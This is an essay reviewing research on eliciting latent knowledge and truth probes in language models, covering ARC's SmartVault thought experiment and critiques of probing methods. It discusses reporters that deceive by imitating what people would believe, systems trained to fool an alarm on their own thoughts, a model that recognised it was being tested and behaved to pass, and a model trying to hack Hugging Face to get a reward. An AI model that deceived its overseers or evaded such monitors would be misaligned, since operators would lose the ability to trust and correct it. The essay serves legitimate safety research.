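Christiano and colleagues avoid part of the mismatch problem by limiting "narrow" elicitation to questions that already make sense to the person asking and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what had happened.

For example, a predictor might represent the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects. Its owner asks, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" If nobody has touched the chair, the reporter should answer yes. If someone has secretly swapped it for a copy, or replaced it one tiny piece at a time, the reporter must not answer that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. Philosophers could argue about whether the gradually replaced chair is still the same one, but the owner mainly needs to know that someone interfered with it.

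This restriction leaves gaps. Suppose someone asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain made him say it. Most people can explain such a choice only as chance, so narrow elicitation would accept "chance" as the answer. It would be different if the machines made Bob say that Paris is the capital of France, because people would explain that by saying he learned it, and that explanation would be false.

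Christiano and colleagues accept these gaps because they think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can answer the harder questions later. This plan is reasonable for theft and sensor tampering but less convincing for slow influences on people's judgement, which may never raise a clear-cut question. Christiano and colleagues discuss those influences separately.

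Asking narrower questions doesn't simplify the translation either. "Is the diamond in the vault?" is already a narrow question, but a predictor could still spread the answer across millions of variables.

### How a complex translation can supply its own answers

Training the reporter to be as simple as possible might produce a direct translator rather than a human simulator. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. For a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be simpler, and training for simplicity would then favour the wrong reporter.

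One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Imaginary people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and have learned to recognise objects from patterns in these counts. One kind of object has a size of 5 and moves diagonally. An AI predicts the same counts by tracking every cell.

To say whether such an object is present, a direct translator must store the pattern of cells that makes it up. This is easy for an object of 5 cells. If the object had 5 million cells, the translator would have to store a far larger pattern, while the people's description of how the object behaves might hardly change. The human simulator uses only that description, so it would then be simpler than the direct translator.

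The Game of Life is an artificial case, and Christiano and colleagues concede that a similar example based on real physics could not grow forever. They are mainly concerned with future systems but think translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

Interpretability researchers, who study how a network computes its outputs, face the same difficulty even if they never train a reporter. In an appendix on interpretability, Christiano and colleagues ask how complex interpretations will need to be and how researchers will decide which are correct. If a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, researchers can find it by looking. They might confuse it with a neuron for what a human would believe, but they could check how each relates to other neurons. The task is much harder if the concept is a very complicated function of the activations, perhaps more complicated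 than the predictor itself. Such a function can easily "make up" the structure researchers hope to find.

A method for reading a network's knowledge could itself supply the knowledge it appears to find. Suppose a table has 10,000 entries, each listing the network's activations for one training case and the answer a person gave. Looking up activations in this table will reproduce every training answer, no matter what the network computed, because the answers are stored in the table. Real methods fall somewhere between using such a table and reading a single neuron. The more freely designers can adjust a method, the weaker its success is as evidence about the network.

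The truth probes described earlier are much closer to the single neuron. Marks and Tegmark's simplest probe was the difference between two averages, yet it worked on subjects it was not trained on, which a table of memorised cases could not do. This is good evidence that some human concepts have simple counterparts in today's networks, at least where the facts are plain and uncontroversial.

For cases where the counterpart might not be simple, Christiano and colleagues suggest that developers train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that imitates people would not report tampering that people cannot see, so even a lone warning deserves attention. This method needs only one reporter to be a good translator, but it fails if they all imitate people.

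### Interpretations that make any answers true

There is a more general version of this worry in logic. An interpretation, in the logician's sense, assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each property. "Socrates is mortal" is true under an interpretation if the object assigned to "Socrates", which doesn't have to be Socrates, belongs to the set assigned to "mortal". Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not", has an interpretation that makes every sentence in the set true, and the objects in that interpretation can be whole numbers.

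A network has many activations that could be used to define a phrase like "the diamond is there". Suppose one activation is 4, 7 and 9 in three runs of the SmartVault, and the owner says that the diamond is there in the runs with 4 and 9 but not in the run with 7. You could define the phrase to mean that this activation is 4 or 9, which would make all the owner's answers true even if the activation actually tracks the time of day. A reporter could do the same on a larger scale by predicting what a person would say, then choosing definitions that make it true. It would apply its definitions faithfully and still give the same answers as a human simulator.

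*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers can't rule this out just by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected, if they can interpret the activations however they like. The paper studies causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

In this kind of test, researchers choose a reversible function, called an alignment map, that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They assign some of these numbers to a variable in the algorithm. They copy those numbers from a run on one input into a run on another, convert the list back into activations and let the network finish. They then count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's output when its variable is changed in the same way.

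Sutter and colleagues prove that some alignment map will match any network to any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different activations. They also tested language models on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". With flexible maps, they got a perfect score from untrained models with random weights.

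This argument applies to today's networks as much as to future ones, but researchers can answer it by restricting the map. Sutter and colleagues say the problem does not arise if the map must be linear. However, a linear map may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, and they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

It is unclear how much a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that, as of 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to use a non-linear representation for a variable in its computation. The two claims may be compatible, since some of the evidence for non-linear encoding comes from small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

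Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on. This suggests that interpretations are not pure invention, because training affects how easily researchers can find them. It is another reason to test reading methods on untrained networks, as Alain and Bengio did.

Christiano and colleagues considered building a similar check into training, by penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator would work with many of them because it needs only the predicted footage, whereas a true dictionary depends on the details of one predictor and would produce gibberish with another. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by giving nonsense answers whenever it detected a different predictor. The check is more reliable when run only after training, because training has then not rewarded the reporter for passing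 it.

### More capable systems and training against an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that humanity should back away from building superhuman AI, say that reading an AI's thoughts would help but would not solve the problem. They make this point in "Why not just read the AI's thoughts?", in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

People who hold this view begin by arguing that networks are poorly understood, which they say the researchers who study networks' internals openly admit. For example, no engineer can say exactly which mechanisms cause a model to make up answers, let alone remove them. This is a fair criticism of the field, but people can read a fact without understanding the mechanism behind it. Gekhman and colleagues' probe often ranked a correct answer above the wrong ones, even though no one knew how the model had stored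 it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs' thoughts to get harder to read, because the thoughts of today's AIs are probably fairly basic compared with a superintelligence's. They doubt that other AIs could read them for us. A weak AI would probably struggle as much as human researchers do, and one capable enough to succeed might itself be dangerous.

This is a prediction about systems that nobody can test yet. Wentworth and Lorell describe signs of convergence that count against it, but those signs come from people and existing networks. Narrow elicitation is a better reply. The SmartVault's owner only needs to learn that the diamond will be gone, not to follow a brilliant plan for stealing it. A system planning the theft would probably have to represent that fact, even if the rest of its reasoning was unfamiliar. But the fact might still be hard to find among everything else the system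 represents.

The last argument from Yudkowsky and Soares applies even if developers can detect a system's dangerous thoughts. Suppose developers build an alarm for such thoughts and train the system until the alarm stops going off. This rewards any change that prevents the alarm, so the system might stop having the thoughts or might keep having them in a form the alarm doesn't detect. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is far easier to train an AI to fool the alarm than to give it good aims. A system whose preferences differed from its operators' would still get more of what it preferred by working against them.

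This argument could apply to any system that developers train against a reading method, not only to a superintelligence. Developers can avoid much of the problem by keeping the alarm out of training and using it only to decide whether to stop, investigate or withhold a system. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers would stop, and better reading methods would not remove that doubt. Even careful developers would face a weaker form of the problem if they discarded each version that set off the alarm and kept trying until one passed, because that version might have passed only because the alarm could not read it.

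## The objection that elicitation research lacks grounding in deployed systems

Someone could accept that networks hold latent knowledge that may be hard to read, and still doubt that work on the ELK problem is worth doing. ELK began with an imaginary building run by an AI that reasons with a Bayes net, and the language models now in use were not designed to reason that way. ARC rejects a method once someone describes a possible case in which it fails, even if it would work on every system that people actually train. Because the theorists work only on paper, they may never discover their mistakes.

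Christiano and colleagues report that many machine-learning researchers were sceptical of theoretical alignment research because they thought that it lacked good feedback and that "the connection to risks is too tenuous". Christiano and colleagues don't name these researchers, but say they share many of the concerns.

The objection applies mainly to ARC's theory and to how much attention experimenters should pay to that theory. Burns, Mallen and their colleagues ran experiments on trained language models, so their work isn't purely hypothetical.

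### The imaginary vault and its Bayes net

Christiano and colleagues concede that any real predictor will be messy. It might rely on rough correlations, use different models of the world in different situations, or run algorithms that nobody has thought of.

Christiano and colleagues still defend the Bayes net as a test case, because a predictor could reason that way at least some of the time, and such reasoning shouldn't force a reporter to lie. An honest reporter would only have to find the diamond's position and translate it. If a training method can't reliably produce a reporter that is so easy to specify, there is little reason to trust the method when a network spreads the answer over thousands of activations. They also tried other simple test cases and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them. They expect messiness to make honest reporting harder, if it makes any difference.

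The counterexample shows that a dishonest reporter would fit the training data as well as an honest one. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the method, but it doesn't show that the method would fail on a real network. Whether training produces the honest or the dishonest reporter depends on how real networks learn, which a Bayes net on paper can't show.

Real networks may also have helpful structure that the test case lacks. Marks and Tegmark's simplest probe worked because their models represented true and false statements differently along a single direction, which nobody could have worked out by thinking about the vault. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models", but says it lets researchers consider many ideas quickly.

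The vault is a caricature of systems whose plans are too complicated for people to follow. Developers could refuse to build such systems, but Christiano and colleagues worry that the systems would be so effective that somebody would build them anyway. Their less whimsical example is AI systems building a factory in Tanzania so complicated that no person can tell whether it will make tiny drones designed to kill everyone. This isn't a present-day problem either, so the defence of the scenario depends on a forecast about future systems.

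### Planning for the worst case

A doctor who applied ARC's standard might reject every antibiotic, since one can always describe bacteria that would resist it. An engineer choosing between two imperfect methods wants to know how likely each is to fail, which a counterexample doesn't show.

Christiano and colleagues insist on the worst case because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level. For example, a method that depends on people catching an AI's tricks might fail quickly once the AI becomes better than people at the relevant task. There might be no clear warning and no time to develop a replacement.

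Christiano and colleagues also argue that optimists already rely on assumptions about ELK. Some expect it to be easy, perhaps because a model trained to answer simple questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly. Others expect to use weaker AI systems, whose work people can break into pieces small enough to check, until those systems help find a better approach. The researchers had not met anyone who expected the problem to arise in practice and was content never to solve it.

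Either bet might succeed. Worst-case research doesn't settle which one will, but it can help people choose between them even if it never produces a complete solution. Experimenters can decide what to measure once they know how a method could fail. The research also shows how far to trust other safety proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question. Mallen and colleagues, for example, used quirky models to turn a theoretical ambiguity, between the direct translator and the human simulator, into an experiment.

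Christiano and colleagues think the best practical attempt at ELK would use many of the ideas that failed their standard when they found counterexamples.

### The game of builder and breaker

ARC answers the complaint about weak feedback with a game in which a builder proposes a method for training an honest reporter and a breaker describes a case where that method would produce a dishonest one. The builder can object that the case is implausible and ask for more details. If the case holds up, the builder must propose another method. To win, the breaker must argue that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer and knew better.

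Christiano and colleagues play several rounds, and the breaker wins the first with the human simulator. The builder then suggests having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and supply the correct labels afterwards. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses flaw 9 to fake the footage. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates observers now gets the case wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

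The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it fails when the vault's AI uses a trick that no person could have thought of, such as an obscure physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

The builder therefore proposes that AI assistants teach people about transistors, and about everything else the vault's AI has learned, so that operators can stage those tricks too. The breaker answers that this could take too much computing power. A network can learn to predict how proteins fold without anyone learning why they fold that way, and training a system that could also explain it might take far more. A solution to ELK has to take about as much computing power as training the original model. If the available computing power runs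 out before people have learned everything the AI knows, a reporter that imitates the best-informed people will fit every label and still miss whatever they haven't learned.

The game provides real feedback, because each round exposes an assumption that the proposal depended on. Researchers can also examine many proposals in the time it would take to program and test one. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, recommended the game to newcomers in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, partly because it requires one move and a counter-move instead of the solution to an overwhelming problem.

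But the game gives weaker feedback than a proof or an experiment. ARC has no formal definition of what a model knows, so people have to judge who has won a round. The players also can't learn facts about trained networks by arguing. Mallen and colleagues had to run models to find that labelled probes sometimes began to follow the model's output in its later layers.

### The prize contest and ARC's change of direction

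When they published in December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano's own estimates were more guarded, with perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change how they saw the problem.

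The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* soon offered the public between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy that could handle every counterexample described so far. A proposal could win without solving ELK, as long as defeating it required a new counterexample. The center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to eight of the 25 people who entered.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals by the end of the contest. According to its *ELK prize results*, it gave 32 prizes of at most $20,000 each and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 altogether. The results group about 90% of the proposals into main families and describe the counterexample or difficulty that ARC saw in each family.

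One prize-winning proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's activations barely change. In its example, a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond in its place. The thief raises the screen faster on each attempt, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames and a viewer notices nothing. What happens in the room has hardly changed between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answer, while a human simulator switches from "gone" to "there".

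ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores what it knows as a list of sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly. The contest's rules required only that such a predictor be possible, and it is. But anyone who wanted to use the method on a real system would need to know how often small changes in a trained network's activations go with large changes in the facts. The grounding objection is strongest here, because researchers could measure this but the contest gave them no reason to.

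Another group of entrants proposed training a series of reporters alongside gradually more powerful predictors. The first reporter would be honest because the first predictor is simple, and each later one would need only a small update. ARC says many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system made honest early in training will stay honest. ARC replied that a predictor might acquire a new way of making predictions. The reporter would then have to learn from scratch how to translate the predictor's knowledge, and imitating a person might be easier to learn. Again, researchers could look for such jumps while training a real model.

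The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was pleased with the quality of the entries and found some new ideas in them, but most explored approaches it had already considered. This could be because ARC had surveyed the possibilities well, or because people who start from the same hypothetical vault tend to think of the same things.

In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a different approach to the diamond example. Developers would look for cases where the model predicts a diamond on camera for an unusual reason, rather than train a reporter to answer questions. Two years later, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* said that ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the original ELK document.

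To recognise an unusual reason, developers first need an account of the usual one, so ARC now studies how to explain a network's behaviour mathematically. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes "mechanistic" estimates, which never assume that the cases you haven't seen resemble the cases you have. Its example involves prime factors. Give every whole number up to a million the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. To estimate the average, you check 100 numbers, and 60 turn out to be +1 and 40 to be −1. Ordinary sampling assumes that the rest are similar:

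(60 − 40) / 100 = 0.2

A mechanistic estimate starts instead from the assumption that the two values are equally common and that one number's value tells you nothing about another's. The numbers you haven't checked then contribute zero:

(60 − 40) / 1,000,000 = 0.00002

This matters for safety because a model might behave well in every test but badly elsewhere, and an estimate extrapolated from the tests would miss the danger.

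ARC has used related ideas to estimate the average output of simple networks more efficiently than sampling can, but it measured this advantage on networks with random weights. In an earlier study on small language models, a method inspired by this approach beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but it didn't beat methods that search for inputs that trigger those outputs. The search for unusual reasons, the part closest to ELK, is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has yet turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

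This record supports the objection more than it supports ARC's early optimism. After nearly five years, no published strategy has passed ARC's test, and ARC has not shown that the task is impossible. Dmitry Vaintrob, commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, liked many of ARC's ideas but wanted a less ambitious version of the agenda that would check its assumptions and work alongside other interpretability research. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique it had read since starting on the agenda.

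Christiano has returned to ARC as executive director after advising governments and AI developers. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates about a 10% chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He also says that the current plan makes a specific claim that could be false, and that if the plan fails, there is a good chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months. This answers the complaint about feedback better than the game did.

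### Judging research by present-day tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in December 2025, makes a broader version of the objection, about interpretability rather than ELK specifically. It explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks after disappointing progress by itself and others. The team now chooses a goal that matters for safety and then a proxy task, a test on today's models that would show whether the research is getting closer to the goal.

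The team had learned this from its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a short list of recognisable features. It measured progress by how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals. The match improved, but nobody knew how much the improvement mattered. The researchers learned more when they tried the features on tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. Theorists who have no task to test their ideas on get even fewer chances to discover such mistakes.

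Elicitation as a goal does well by this standard. DeepMind's examples of good proxy tasks include training a hidden goal into a model to see whether other researchers can find it, and extracting harmful knowledge from a model trained to refuse. The argument therefore counts against ARC's way of working much more than against research on latent knowledge.

Google DeepMind also warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only detects the thought "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a poor benchmark but miss a model that deceives people more carefully. To find that weakness before relying on the detector, someone has to imagine a deceptive model that it would miss, which is the breaker's job in ARC's game. Experimenters could use the game this way without accepting that one counterexample rules out a method.

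A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have worked on something else if they had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. They believe too many already do, because researchers enjoy this kind of work most.

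Dan Hendrycks, who had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, said the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He was criticizing the attempt to explain networks mechanism by mechanism. Probing for a single fact is a much narrower task, and its record should be judged separately.

### How long people can afford to wait

Google DeepMind and ARC disagree most clearly about timing. When today's models offer only very poor proxy tasks, DeepMind usually advises waiting for more capable models that allow better ones. Christiano and colleagues wanted to start early because they feared that people might urgently need the results soon after the experiments became straightforward. A model capable enough to fool its evaluators in an interesting way is a good subject for an experiment, but someone may already be using it for important work.

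In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If that happens, he expects people to gain months or years by slowing down, and to spend much of that time on emergencies. He also doubts that watching the methods fail would suggest how to fix them. He sees nothing conceptually new in the step from a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get a reward to one that would try to take over a government.

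If he is right, some people should work on the theory now. But his numbers imply a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle be enough, though he thinks developers could still fail by applying them badly. He also admits that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding, which he now thinks should make up the large majority of alignment work. He asks for a bit of effort on fundamentally new approaches, and the DeepMind team could probably accept that, since it doesn't want ambitious research to stop.

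### Testing ELK on work that people struggle to check

One of ARC's reasons for working on theory rather than experiments is much weaker now. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues said that some of the problems they cared about were hard to test because models were too weak. By December 2025, Google DeepMind was reporting that far more capable models had made it possible to study new questions experimentally. One model, for instance, could recognise when it was being tested and chose its most ethical behaviour to pass the test.

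Mathematics could offer a closer test of ELK. Suppose a model writes hundreds of long proofs, and also writes some of them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The rest are only in ordinary mathematical prose, and experts would need months to check them.

A mathematician with one of the unchecked proofs would be in a similar position to the vault's owner. The proof might look right, and it would help to know whether the model's activations contain any sign that a step is wrong. The two cases would be even more alike if training had rewarded the model for convincing its graders, because a convincing false proof would have earned the same reward as a true one.

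Such proofs could also provide the kind of test that research on latent knowledge usually lacks. Researchers could train a probe on proofs that experts had judged, apply it to unchecked proofs, and later translate some of those into Lean to find out which were correct. The most useful cases would be flawed proofs that experts had accepted, because a probe should accept them if it tracks what convinces experts but reject them if it tracks correctness.

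The resemblance to ELK has limits. A thief can hide what happens in the vault from every camera, but a proof's argument is written out, and a mathematician with enough time can find the gap. Lean also gives people an independent check that the vault's owner doesn't have, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original. An error in a proof may also be a mistake that the model didn't notice and doesn't represent internally, whereas the vault's predictor has to represent the theft to predict the footage correctly.

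## Whether a successful probe shows what the network knows

A probe can be accurate whether or not the network uses the information it holds. The probe may also be detecting some other property that usually accompanies truth, or it may have learned the answers itself.

### What counts as knowing

Christiano and colleagues do not define knowing, but the breaker in ARC's game has to argue that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. In the SmartVault example, the argument is that the predictor must keep track of the theft to predict later footage. On this reading, a system knows a fact when the fact contributes to what it does. A probe's accuracy cannot show that, because it measures only what someone else could extract from the network.

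The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ask whether probes find anything like a belief. You can infer people's beliefs from what they do. If someone keeps investing in the stock market, for example, they presumably expect it to rise, even if they never say so. A language model only produces text, and everything in the prompt can influence that text, so no clever prompt can reveal what the model "really" thinks. When you ask a model what it believes, it probably doesn't inspect its activations. It only has to give an answer that fits its training.

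Reading the activations might avoid these problems, so Levinstein and Herrmann tested a basic requirement, that anyone who believes a statement should disbelieve its negation. They rebuilt an earlier team's probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained the probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. On scientific facts, a subject left out of the training, the probes were right 81–83% of the time.

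Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. A probe that completely ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, since it would be right only where it had been wrong before, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. They then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%, even though the training data now included a labelled, un-negated version of every test statement.

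The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple statements but not elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann admit that more negated examples would probably have produced better probes, but researchers cannot include every kind of statement that might matter later. Marks and Tegmark had more success with simpler probes trained on statements about cities and their negations.

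A failed probe doesn't show that a model has no beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann reject the arguments that language models cannot have any. Tracking the truth can help a system with other tasks, such as predicting text, so they treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question.

Some researchers look for beliefs in a model's behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, credits a model with a belief when its answers stay consistent across related questions, and finds that larger models are more consistent. Consistency is a reasonable minimum requirement for belief, but a human simulator could meet it too, because the person it imitates also has fairly consistent beliefs.

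*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) connects probes to behaviour more directly. It applied probes trained on ordinary true and false statements to a model's own answers. The probes' scores did not always match whether an answer was correct, but they helped predict whether the model would retract it. One explanation is that the probes read what the model treats as true, which is sometimes false. Such a probe would be useful for ELK, which aims to elicit the system's own view of the diamond in the SmartVault, including its honest mistakes.

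### Testing the probe with random labels

One way to find out how much of the work a probe does by itself is to give it a task whose answers the network cannot have learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed this for probes that detect grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it. "Cat" might count as a verb wherever it appears, and "run" as an adjective. A probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. Its selectivity is

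selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control, while another scores 95% and 65%. The second probe is slightly less accurate, but its success is better evidence about the network because its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 30 points instead of 7. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy.

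A good control has to be able to use the same shortcut as the probe it is compared with. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation came. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

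Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random labels. This low selectivity suggested that the method was learning much of the task itself, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random labels may be more closely related to the network's activations than they seem, because the labels depend on which word the network is processing, and the activations contain that information.

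Control tasks can show that a probe has memorised its labels, but not that it tracks something other than truth, which is a more serious limit for truth probes. A probe that tracks what most people believe would pass, because it would do well on real labels and badly on random ones.

### Testing use by changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by changing the activations that carry it, as Marks and Tegmark did when they made models label false statements TRUE. A change in the output shows that the altered direction can influence the answer. An unchanged output is harder to interpret.

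Suppose a network stores a fact twice, in activations a₁ and a₂. Each is +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the network answers "true" when a₁ + a₂ is above zero. A probe can read the fact perfectly from a₁. Setting a₁ to 0 doesn't change the sign of the sum, so the network gives the same answers even though it normally uses a₁. If a third activation, a₃, also tracks the fact but has no connection to the output, setting it to 0 doesn't change the answers either, because the network never uses it.

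For this reason, *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information. After each removal, researchers should fit a new probe to see whether the fact is still readable elsewhere. In the imaginary network, a new probe would find it in a₂. An unchanged answer suggests that the network can do without the fact only when no new probe can find it.

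The same paper shows that a control task reveals little about whether a network uses the information a probe finds. In one of its tasks, telling odd counts from even ones, the real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time and the control probes about 50%. The activations clearly contained the information, but the researchers needed other experiments to find out what the networks did with it.

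### Why any yes-or-no property can pass for knowledge

Burns and colleagues hoped to identify truth with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a probe that gives confident and opposite scores to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. They expected few properties other than truth to behave this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions can meet the method's criteria equally well.

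The proof takes only a few lines. Choose any property h that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. For example, h could be 1 whenever the question has an even number of letters. Now let the probe give these scores:

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The part of the CCS loss that checks whether the scores add up to 1 is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

The part that checks for confidence is

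min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The total loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's final answer is

[h + (1 − (1 − h))] / 2 = h

This probe would answer "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "No" to the rest, and CCS would have no reason to prefer a probe that tracked the truth. (A real probe's sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, but it can come as close as you like.)

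Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect probes, using a corrected loss that treats scores near 0 and scores near 1 alike. Suppose a probe gives the two versions of a question 0.9 and 0.2. Replacing each score p with 1 − p gives 0.1 and 0.8. In both cases, the sum differs from 1 by 0.1 and the most confident score is 0.1 away from 0 or 1, so the loss stays the same while the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The same replacement can reverse the answers to any chosen set of questions.

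The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To track whether the number of letters is even, a linear probe would need activations that encode whether the final "Yes" or "No" correctly answers that question. A network is unlikely to compute this because it is of little use. What the probe learns therefore depends on which suitable property is most prominent in the activations. That property could be truth, but the loss does not guarantee it.

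### A probe that learned Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tried to make other properties more prominent. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and asked whether each review was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods usually classified the reviews well. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

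Real data rarely contains anything so odd, so the next experiment added a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave the review and her opinion of it, positive or negative, which the researchers chose at random. It ended with "I think it is" followed by one of the two answers. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to classify the reviews.

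This is close to what ELK researchers fear, because the probes' output matched a person's view instead of the facts. But Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The probes could instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion. Whatever the probes found, the experiment shows that CCS can miss the answer researchers want.

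In a subtler prompt, Alice chose the right topic for some texts but the wrong one whenever the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include her opinion of the text in question. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. All the probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting weights. The two simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

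Alice's opinion distracted the probes less easily in an instruction-tuned version of T5, where Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat it several times to get a similar effect. A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, although they scored it on its own training examples. The activations evidently still contained information about the reviews, but the unsupervised methods picked out something else.

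Farquhar and colleagues expect that better consistency checks will also fail to identify a model's own knowledge. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs can be as logically consistent as the model's own knowledge, so consistency alone would not be enough to distinguish them.

### Three conditions that standard tests leave out

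The tests with bananas and imaginary experts are artificial, and CCS is only one method. In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Some of the methods used no labels, while others learned from easy labelled examples in the hope that this would carry over to hard ones.

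Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most prominent property in the data, the examples were evenly split between true and false, and every question had a definite answer. They built datasets without these advantages.

The researchers took school maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and added a professor's opinion that agreed with one solution at random, to make another property more prominent than truth. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers changed the punctuation of one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and changing the tense made even less difference. When a prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. With online comments,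 most methods tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

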